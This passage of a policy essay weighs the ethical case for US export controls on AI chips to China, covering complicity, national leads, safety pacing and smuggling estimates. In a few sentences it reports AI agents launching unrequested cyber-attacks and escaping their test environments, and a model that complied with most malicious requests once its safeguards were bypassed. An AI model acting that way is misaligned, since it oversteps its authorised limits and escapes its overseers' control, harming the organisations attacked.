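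According to a review of Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* in the journal *Mind*, she thinks that wrongfully doing harm is worse than wrongfully allowing it, so a government unsure of a sanction's effects should lean towards not imposing it. She prefers "very limited, highly targeted sanctions" against people who, on strong evidence, contribute significantly to violations. The reviewer infers that her view would condemn many existing restrictions on dual-purpose goods such as oil. A ban on selling advanced chips to anyone in China seems open to the same objection.

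The reviewer objects that a government that permits trade with an abusive regime isn't a bystander, because its law protects the deals. It may therefore be contributing to harm whether it permits the trade or forbids it. The objection seems right about selling chips to a weapons laboratory. It is weaker for the university in Wuhan, because a government that licenses the sale of 800 chips for medical research hasn't contributed much to a missile, unless it had reason to expect the chips to reach the army.

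### Milder measures

CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from the University of Maryland, describes an alternative to denying access to a technology, in which everyone concerned agrees on its acceptable uses and on safeguards or disclosures that make violations easier to detect. A chip buyer, for example, could let inspectors count its chips and examine records of what they ran. But China would have to admit the inspectors, and the records might reveal the buyer's secrets.

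American policy once gave more weight to safeguards. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* traces the change to the 1976 Bucy Report, which was written for the Defense Department under a Texas Instruments executive and shifted the focus from what buyers would do with a technology to what an army could do with it. That simplifies a seller's job, but it also means a buyer can't earn an exception by behaving well.

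Renting out computing might be milder still, since the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But WireScreen's records show that China's Joint Logistics Support Force bought computing time from a commercial Chinese company. The military's work ran on chips already inside the country, so American officials had no shipment to stop. Renting is a safeguard only if the owner checks on customers and has a reason to report them. An American or Malaysian data centre could meet both conditions more easily than a Chinese one.

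The government's recent policy weakens its claim that no milder measure will do. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider allowing H200 sales to Chinese buyers on certain conditions. The H200 is more powerful than the A100, which the government had kept out of China since 2022. If those conditions are good enough for the H200, the Bureau needs to explain why they aren't good enough for a weaker chip or a buyer in a safer country. If they aren't, the prevention argument counts against the January rule.

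### Refusing to take part in persecution

The complicity argument predates the chip controls in American export policy. In CSIS's *Export Controls and Human Rights*, Emily Benson and Catharine Mouradian trace it to 1974, when Americans learned that a company was considering selling voice recognition technology to the Soviet Union. The outcry led to the first export controls based on human rights. After the Arab Spring, in which governments used Western surveillance equipment against protesters, France and Britain led negotiations that added some spyware and monitoring systems to an international control list. In 2020 the Bureau extended human rights review to nearly all controlled items.

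The European Union chose a rule that targets repression more directly. Under a draft that negotiators agreed in November 2020, an exporter who knows that unlisted surveillance items are intended for internal repression must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence (Kanetake, 2021, *Controlling the Export of Digital and Emerging Technologies*).

Less public evidence exists about the use of chips in surveillance than about military demand for them. The Bureau's October 2022 statement of reasons gives no specific example. The best-known case is a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The *New York Times* reported in November 2020 that the centre ran on Intel and Nvidia chips and that the police used it to process surveillance footage. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse.

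That answer shows how much complicity depends on knowledge. On Fabre's account, people have a duty not to facilitate rights violations. A company that bids to supply a police surveillance centre in Xinjiang clearly breaches that duty. A company whose distributor sells to a builder who supplies the police may have done nothing wrong the first time. But once newspapers have reported how its products reached the police, it should ask questions before selling through that distributor again.

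The complicity argument therefore supports refusing buyers who are known or likely to take part in persecution, and requiring sellers to investigate their buyers. It doesn't support refusing the university in Wuhan, because selling chips to a medical researcher doesn't make the seller an accomplice of the police in Urumqi. The objection that any sale strengthens the state that runs the camps would also apply to tractors, which the United States still sells to China.

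### "Someone else will sell"

Sellers often answer that their refusal would change nothing. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument", which holds that a sale is permissible if the victims are no worse off than they would have been without it.

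This argument is stronger for surveillance than one might expect. Benson and Mouradian point out that Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision are major suppliers of AI surveillance technology, and the United States can't easily stop them from using or selling what they make. Reuters found that organisations linked to the Chinese military were seeking and using Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

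Christensen first replies that a seller can rarely know that a sale makes no difference. A rival supplier may charge more, deliver later or have too little stock. Customers usually choose a supplier for a reason, and people buy weapons to affect others, so a seller should presume that the sale will matter. This argument fits the chip trade well. In November 2026 a congressional commission reported that Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Buyers who use shell companies to get Nvidia chips presumably don't think Huawei's are just as good. But a camera network that recognises faces may run well enough on a worse chip, so the argument is stronger for demanding military work than for ordinary policing.

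His main reply applies even if another seller would supply the same goods. A sale can cause what he calls an "expressed harm": the victims reasonably take it to show that the seller gives their interests little weight, and this insult makes their lives worse. Only one country can make a particular sale, so one seller can replace another, but several countries can offer weapons at the same time, and each offer adds an insult. In Christensen's example, Britain has invited Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to a London arms fair, and a French invitation to a different fair wouldn't cancel the insult of the British one.

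The reply is ingenious, but it applies only weakly to chips. Tear gas has few uses besides controlling crowds, but chips have many, so a Uyghur family would have little reason to see contempt in a catalogue that Nvidia sends to universities across Asia. They would have more reason to see it in a bid written for the Xinjiang police. Even then, the insult seems a small part of what is wrong with helping the police track people, and Christensen agrees that someone who judges acts by their consequences would have to weigh the insult against any good the sale does.

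Secret sales are a further problem, because nobody can feel insulted by a sale they never hear about. Christensen answers that there are independent reasons to want an open arms trade, such as preventing corruption. Those reasons explain why governments shouldn't hide sales, but not what would be wrong with a sale that stayed hidden.

Christensen also sketches another answer that seems more convincing, though he doesn't develop it. A seller who uses the inconsequence argument treats other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for profit. In an example he borrows from Victor Tadros, a soldier about to kill a villager offers Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. Jim shouldn't accept, even though the villager will die either way. Christensen notes that Jim intends the death, while an arms dealer may only foresee how the customer will use the weapons. Still, a company that takes money to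 equip a surveillance centre gains from persecution in a way that a company that refuses doesn't.

Christensen suggests that a seller might avoid the insult by giving much of the profit to the victims. Britain, for example, could have given its tear-gas profits to Hong Kong's democracy movement. The American government's 25% charge on H200 sales to China doesn't send money to victims, and if an H200 did reach the police in Urumqi, the government would have profited from the sale.

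Critics of sanctions also doubt that cutting trade helps oppressed people. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Armstrong cites research in which sanctions failed at least twice as often as they succeeded, even by the most optimistic count, and he says dictators under pressure may crack down harder. But most of those sanctions were meant to change a government's policy, and Armstrong is writing about buying from dictatorships rather than selling to them. Refusing to equip a police force can succeed, within its limits, even if the government doesn't change its policy, because the police may end up with worse equipment or the seller may only want to avoid taking part in repression.

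### Restricting users instead of uses

The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels doubt that security explains the controls as neatly as the Bureau suggested. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, they argue that the 2022 rules deliberately blurred the line between military confrontation and economic competition. They also call China's military-civil fusion a mirror image of American industrial policy, which has treated commercial and military leadership as parts of the same goal since the 1990s.

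A research scholar at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center took the criticism further in a response to their essay, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Export Control as National Security Policy*. The scholar objected that such controls follow the principle that "Guns are good as long as they are pointed at the other side," seeking safety by restricting who uses a technology instead of its harmful uses.

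A defender can reply that restricting users is sometimes the only way to restrict a use. American officials can't see what every chip in China is computing, so they can't enforce a ban on missile design alone. They also can't search a laboratory in Wuhan or put its director on trial, as they could in Ohio. Where a user lives is therefore some evidence of how well the government could prevent or punish misuse, even if people in Wuhan are no more likely to misuse the technology than people in Ohio.

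This reply justifies treating private users differently, but it doesn't cover governments. No American prosecutor is likely to stop the US military from using chips in an unjust war. A defender of the controls has to argue that American forces are less likely to fight one, which may be true but is a political judgement that a Chinese or Iraqi reader need not share. An American official can't avoid that judgement by citing the chips' capabilities, which are the same for either army.

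### Dangerous users at home

Neither the prevention argument nor the complicity argument depends on the buyer's citizenship. If it is wrong to sell chips to someone who will use them to build a weapon for a massacre, it is wrong whether the buyer lives in Wuhan or Chicago. Likewise, if a company shouldn't equip an abusive police force abroad, it shouldn't equip one at home.

The United States doesn't therefore have to license every domestic sale. A milder measure may be enough at home, because the police can get a warrant, a court can order a data centre to hand over its records, and the fear of prison deters some people. But these powers often work only after someone has done damage. When punishment would come too late, as with a plan to release an engineered disease, the government needs to act before the harm is done, and it has the same reason to check large American users as foreign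 ones. It could, for instance, require American data centres to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing.

The scope of the October 2022 rule partly fits this explanation. The Bureau didn't apply the new chip requirement to deemed exports, so the rule treated a Chinese engineer working in California, who was subject to American courts, differently from a laboratory in China.

Hecht reports Fabre's view that hypocrisy doesn't always disqualify a government from imposing sanctions, which seems right. If the United States fails to control a dangerous laboratory in Texas, it isn't then obliged to supply one in Wuhan, because its hypocrisy wouldn't reduce the harm to that laboratory's victims. But neglecting comparable dangers at home makes it less believable that the controls are meant to prevent harm.

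The two harm arguments do not justify restricting every foreign buyer. A hospital in Lima may be no more dangerous than one in Cleveland, and if it accepts inspections that make its chips as easy to supervise, neither argument gives the United States a reason to treat it worse. To refuse it chips anyway, the government would need another reason, such as keeping the country's lead in AI.

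## Keeping a lead over rival states

Even if nobody at the university in Wuhan would ever help design a weapon or track a dissident, the United States might still refuse its chip order, because each advanced chip in China helps Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones.

In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. Sullivan called computing a "force multiplier" because progress in it speeds up work in many other fields. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) points out that the older policy had already restricted some commercial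 technology, if selling it would weaken an American advantage with possible military uses. Sullivan changed how large an advantage the United States sought. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the October 2022 rules as intended to slow Chinese development dramatically, or even freeze it.

A government can reach a lead of two generations and then sell whatever doesn't threaten it. "As large as possible" never permits a sale, since refusing one more chip always adds a little to the lead. It also gives officials nothing to weigh against the university's loss, because a lead is only worth something for what it achieves. People who defend the American lead mention three things it might achieve:

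- *Better government of AI.* Democracies should have the strongest AI because they will use it better than dictatorships.
- *Protection from domination.* A lead stops a rival from becoming militarily dominant.
- *Time for safety.* A country that is well ahead can afford to develop AI more carefully.

The same people often hold all three views, but each supports a different policy.

### Which governments should have the strongest AI

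Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, defends democratic leadership in AI at length in *2028*, a paper published in May 2026. The paper argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It cites the facial recognition and biometric surveillance that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang. It also argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for everyone else's AI.

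Many Chinese citizens could accept the argument about enforcers. A lawyer in Wuhan who fears arrest has more to lose from automated repression than anyone in Ohio does. But her safety depends on what the Chinese state can do, and once Chinese models can read everybody's messages, a better model in California doesn't protect her. In the paper's favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030. She would gain a year or two, which may be valuable, but she would gain just as much if American progress slowed by the same amount as China's.

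Basing the argument on a rival's form of government at least avoids condemning its people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he was concerned about authoritarian government wherever it exists, and that his view would be completely different if China had liberalised.

American policy doesn't follow this principle. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to a company owned by the government of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Brazil and Indonesia, even though both hold competitive elections.

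Someone also has to decide which governments count as democratic, and few governments would judge themselves undemocratic. The Chinese government calls its own system a "whole-process people's democracy". A defender of the controls can fairly reply that some cases are easy, since Chinese voters cannot remove the Communist Party from power. But a country that claims a right to the strongest AI because it is democratic should also state what would make it lose that right, and no American chip rule includes such a condition.

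Even a clearly democratic state gives outsiders limited protection. The data-centre owner in Johor has no vote in American elections, and may have as much reason to fear American power as Chinese power.

### Preventing military domination

The argument about domination compares countries directly, so it depends on keeping a lead. Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, creating a "bipolar" world. He doubted that this world would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If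 China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

On this view, chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing, but meaningfully lagged only in computing.

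In a footnote, Amodei says that the goal is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. A person in China could share that aim if it applied to every country, but Amodei would pursue it by having the United States and its allies take a "commanding and long-lasting lead". His only reason for seeking more than parity is that parity would shift to China's advantage. If he is right, the United States needs a lead large enough to offset China's manufacturing capacity, which is much smaller than the largest lead possible.

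In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Besides AI, drones need minerals, components, trained crews and a way to reach the battlefield. Bauschard argues that specific gaps matter, such as one side's ability to launch cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from. This seems right, and focusing on such gaps would make controls easier to justify, because officials who can name the gap they fear can also say which chips, in what quantities, would create it.

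Anthropic's 2026 paper, by contrast, describes a competition on four fronts, including how widely each country's AI sells abroad. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic plausibly argues that widespread Chinese data centres would give Beijing influence over the countries that used them, but American data centres would give Washington the same influence. Ordinary commercial sales, such as a Chinese company selling cheap medical software in Peru, are also not a form of conquest.

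At this point the military argument has become an economic one. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026) argues that competition in the industries that matter for national power is "win-lose", so allied countries lose whatever market share China gains. An American steelworker might find that a good reason for export controls, but nobody could use it to justify them to a Chinese worker.

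### Time to make AI safer

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Opponents of American safety laws had argued that if the country slowed itself down, China would overtake it, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, however, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. Export controls widen the lead by slowing China down. The United States could also widen it by speeding up, but that would leave less time for care.

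Two years was also the largest lead he thought feasible. In April 2026 Mahmood told a House committee that China was generally considered to be about seven months behind. If the United States spent six of those months on safety, it would be one month ahead.

By September 2026, Amodei thought that slowing AI development had become necessary, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyber-attacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Bauschard, Amodei argues in the essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the plan to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on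 export controls".

He therefore thinks the United States can slow down up to a limit even if China does not, and that the controls raise that limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the November essay also backs three export-control bills and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Hal Brands asks for more in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), where he argues that if the United States is thinking of slowing down, it has to get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint too.

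Others think the limit is less tight than it looks. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its much larger supply of computing power, not a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep pace afterwards. Slowing down would also give American labs time to secure their models against theft, which could quickly erase their lead. *America First* suggests, speculatively by its own account, that slower American releases would also slow foreign models if those are partly derived from American ones.

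All of this shows that the United States could give up some of its lead for safety, but not that it will. American companies also race one another, and would continue to even if China disappeared. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes them as racing for market share and investors' cash. Sullivan's goal leaves no room for giving up any of the lead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and the "breathing room" it provides is for setting rules and norms.

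Delaying a model by six months for safety testing also delays the army's use of it, so safety and military advantage compete. A government that defends export controls as a way to gain time for safety therefore needs to show that it is using the time, most naturally by passing a law that requires its own companies to take precautions. Amodei proposes such a law, with audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress passed it, the safety argument would be the easiest of the three arguments for foreigners to accept, since people in Wuhan also need protection from AI that nobody controls. Without such a law, the university is giving up its chips for the sake of precautions that American companies may never take.

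### Trading places with China

One way to test a justification for export controls is to reverse the countries and see whether it still seems good. Americans can do this with China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule, under which a company anywhere in the world could need a Chinese licence to pass on a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. A month later China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with the United States, but the rule can be used for this test whether or not it is in force.

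If a Chinese official defended the rule on magnet exports by saying that China must keep as large a lead as possible in magnets, no American carmaker would accept that. Saying that China wanted only to prevent American military dominance would not help, because the carmaker uses the magnets in electric windows. Americans would have a much weaker complaint if China refused magnets only to a missile factory and had good evidence that someone would use the missiles in an unjust attack.

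By the same standard, the United States can justify refusing chips to a weapons laboratory more easily than it can justify keeping the whole Chinese economy behind. The standard also applies to China's government. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". If it is wrong for the United States to seek hegemony by restricting chip exports, it is also wrong for China to seek it by restricting magnet exports.

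Reversing the two countries' roles is only fair if they are alike in the relevant respects, and they may differ on safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If China were ahead and promised to use its lead for safety, these findings would give Americans grounds to doubt the promise.

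But Chinese readers have reason to doubt American companies. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer of 2026, and the company has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. A country's record is a better basis for a claim to lead than nationality or a constitution because either country could improve its record, though this also means that the United States could lose the claim.

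### Whether denial feeds the race

Critics say that the controls create the race they are meant to help the United States win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people at every kind of mental work) will win the contest. People who believe this will rush to build it first. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. A Chinese official who read that recommendation alongside the chip rules could reasonably conclude that China had to hurry too.

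The objection is partly right. Denying China chips probably makes it more eager to catch up, but it also makes catching up harder. American companies are under pressure because of how close their rivals are, not how hard those rivals are trying. If the controls keep China two years behind, American labs have more room to be careful, however hard Chinese engineers work. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, so at least some of the effort would have happened anyway.

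This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. The first is that the lead may frighten China into doing something worse than hurrying. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. This danger grows with the size of the expected lead, so it counts most heavily against Sullivan's goal.

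The other part concerns American politics, because defending the controls requires officials and executives to keep telling the public that falling behind China would be a disaster. Companies can then quote those statements to oppose any law that would slow development at home. A government could therefore gain its two-year lead but find that it had persuaded its own voters not to use that time to slow down.

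### Offering terms first

The United States could instead ask China to join it in limiting dangerous AI development before imposing any export controls. It would publish the limits it was ready to accept itself, along with a way of checking compliance, and offer chips to countries that joined. Controls would apply only to countries that refused or cheated.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to slow AI on terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States should aim for a mutual deal and use the threat of "throttling" to encourage one. Anthropic would prefer instead that the United States first build a large lead and then negotiate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't want to "crush our adversaries" and hoped for international rules that would let everyone benefit. But he thought a weaker United States would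 be dominated.

A rival has little reason to make concessions once it has nearly caught up, but it also has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it far behind. An agreement could deal with this by letting China catch up in stages as inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. But the United States would then have to accept eventually losing its lead, which Sullivan's goal rules out.

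An offer would make the controls more coercive in one sense, because it would tell China what it must do to get chips. But it would also make them easier to justify, because China could avoid the penalty by accepting limits that Americans also lived under, and an American official could openly defend the terms to a Chinese one. The offer has to be sincere, however. If the United States set terms that it knew China would reject, such as inspections of Chinese military sites but not American ones, China's refusal would not show that it was unwilling to accept shared limits.

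A fair offer still wouldn't fully answer the complaint of the university in Wuhan, which has no say in whether Beijing accepts. If Beijing refused, the university's complaint would be partly against its own government. The United States could reduce the unfairness by letting individual institutions accept inspections even if their government rejected the agreement, although Beijing might forbid them to.

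So far the two governments have moved only a little in this direction. Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't set terms on which China could buy the chips.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others believe that selling chips to China would protect the American lead better than refusing to. An interviewer on ChinaTalk told Amodei that Nvidia argues every sale it loses in China creates demand for Huawei. Chinese developers who use American chips write software for those chips, which makes switching expensive. Huawei also misses out on revenue and feedback that would help it improve. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American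 technology.

This policy has a moral advantage over denial, because the university gets its 800 chips and the American company gets to sell them. It is less generous than it seems, since dependent customers are valuable partly because the United States can threaten to cut them off later. But a customer who knows this can still decide to buy.

Amodei replied to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement is largely about timing. If the most important advances in AI come in the next few years, it hardly matters how good Huawei's chips are in 2038. If the contest lasts for decades, the United States may be trading a long-lasting advantage for a short one.

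China also might not let itself become dependent on American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Huang says the Chinese military can't rely on American chips, presumably because Washington might cut off the supply, and Beijing can see the same risk to its AI companies. It could let them buy from Nvidia for now while paying Huawei to keep improving its chips, so that they could switch to Chinese ones later.

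### Who profits

Nvidia makes money if it can sell chips to China, while Anthropic and other American AI companies may profit from export controls, since their Chinese competitors would have worse models and there might be more chips left for American buyers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out after the September essay that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, according to Stan. Karpf, an American critic, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow the race down. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that also has an interest in the dispute.

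People who profit from a conclusion may still be right, so a better sign of their credibility is whether they also accept the parts that would cost them money. Amodei supports audits and speed limits that would bind his own company, which counts in his favour, though he also says that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage". Acting on the dependence argument would only require Nvidia to sell more chips.

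Officials have to rely on these companies for much of the evidence. Nvidia knows what its Chinese customers would order, and Anthropic has tested Chinese models against its own. Officials should have this information checked by people who don't stand to gain from the answer.

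## Whether the controls achieve their stated aims

Defending a restriction by its results works only if it achieves them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the university in Wuhan its 800 chips, the university may lose several years of research whether or not the refusal makes anyone safer. If it makes nobody safer, a defender who called that loss the lesser evil has no benefit to weigh against it. The complicity argument would still hold, but it covers only a few buyers.

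A control that was justified at first can also stop being justified. A doctor may prescribe a painful treatment that usually works, but she should stop once tests show it isn't working for this patient. Defenders of the chip controls often respond to bad results by asking for better enforcement. That may be good advice, but in the meantime the controls still burden the university, and the Bureau enforces them with only the inspectors and budgets it has now.

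Leaks also make the burden of the controls less fair. If half the forbidden chips get through, the security benefit shrinks, but a university that obeys the rules still goes without all 800 chips, while a less scrupulous buyer gets whatever it can pay for.

The test of success depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep an American lead, the test is how many chips China gets and whether its models are worse as a result. If it is to limit Chinese weapons, the test is whether the Chinese military gets the chips it needs, which may be very few. If it is to gain time for safety work, the test is how many months separate American and Chinese models and how American companies used that time.

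### How many chips got through

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by the research group Epoch AI. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

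Epoch AI blended two estimates of the quantity of AI chips smuggled into China. The first started with the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

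The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators find. The estimated total is four times the number found if that share is a quarter, and ten times if it is a tenth. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods also share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

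The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time, but only about 3% of the world's. These figures imply that China had less than a tenth of the world total even with the smuggled chips. Smuggling on this scale matters a great deal to Chinese companies, but it hasn't given them close to equal access.

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an article published in November 2026 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a different figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of diverted chips, measured by the electricity they draw. The figure comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip is made and sent, which outsiders can't easily check because it is sold to subscribers. It has no stated time period and leaves out chips that Nvidia designed to fall just within American rules. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts with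 its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so the true number of H100 equivalents may be higher.

In December, Nanos and colleagues at the same firm added evidence from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China, mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. They put the suspicious trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. They concede that the customs category also covers ordinary servers, which are not on the control list, but some of the shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests they were AI servers. The inference is reasonable, but a server's price doesn't show whether its export was licensed.

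None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so all of them understate how much American computing power those companies could use. Such renting was mostly lawful until November 2026.

### The ratio of American to Chinese computing

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) does take rented chips into account. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under two American policies.

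In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences to sell H200 chips to China. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The results also depend on whether China increases its own chip production.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
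|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. If American computing power were 100 units under either policy, Chinese firms would have about 8 units in 2027 under the strict policy and 14 under the transactional one. By 2030, they would have 6 under the strict policy and 20 under the transactional one if Chinese production stayed weak, or 20 and 33 if it grew strongly. The strict policy leaves China with less in every case, but by 2030 the level of Chinese production affects the outcome about as much as the choice of American policy.

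These are projections of future policies, so they don't measure what the controls have achieved since 2022. Rhodium Group treats closing the smuggling and unregulated rental channels as a precondition for either policy, so the transactional scenario doesn't forecast what happens if the United States does nothing. The firm thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, in which Washington commits to neither and Beijing keeps building its own industry.

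Other estimates of the current ratio are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at about seven in November 2026, and Parrack put it at nine in October.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

Wang puts the Chinese lag at six to nine months, less than might be expected of a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that the lag was "several months or more". A Stanford University study earlier that year concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. But the study also considered scientific papers and citations, where China can do well without having the best model.

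The lag is so short partly because Chinese companies learned to get more out of limited computing power. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and that developers responded with more efficient models and software. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the first American rules. In 2024, Gupta, Walker and Reddie made an early version of this argument in *Whack-a-Chip*, citing a model that Tencent ran on another such chip, the H20. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, because the United States has since restricted the H20, lifted the restriction and rewritten the rules for more powerful chips.

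Chinese models may now be falling further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the lag could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the earlier lag at three to six months and says Chinese companies had relied on smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November the American government and AI companies moved against all three. If Chinese models do fall further behind, export controls will be only part of the reason.

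Lower spending by Chinese companies is another explanation for the lag. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies even in a free market.

Still, the controls clearly have some effect, because buyers on the Chinese grey market pay a premium. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, buyers get only half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Wang also says that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use more computing power there.

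The controls have therefore probably gained the United States a lead of some months. This is well short of the two-year lead Amodei hoped for, and nobody can say with confidence how much of it would exist without the controls.

### Military buyers

Export controls can slow China's AI industry even if some chips get through, but keeping chips from its military requires stopping even small purchases. C4ADS (2026) found that between July 2025 and January 2026 Chinese universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and to China's defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far fewer than Epoch AI's 660,000, but they would supply three laboratories like the one that asked for sixteen H100s to model infrared signatures.

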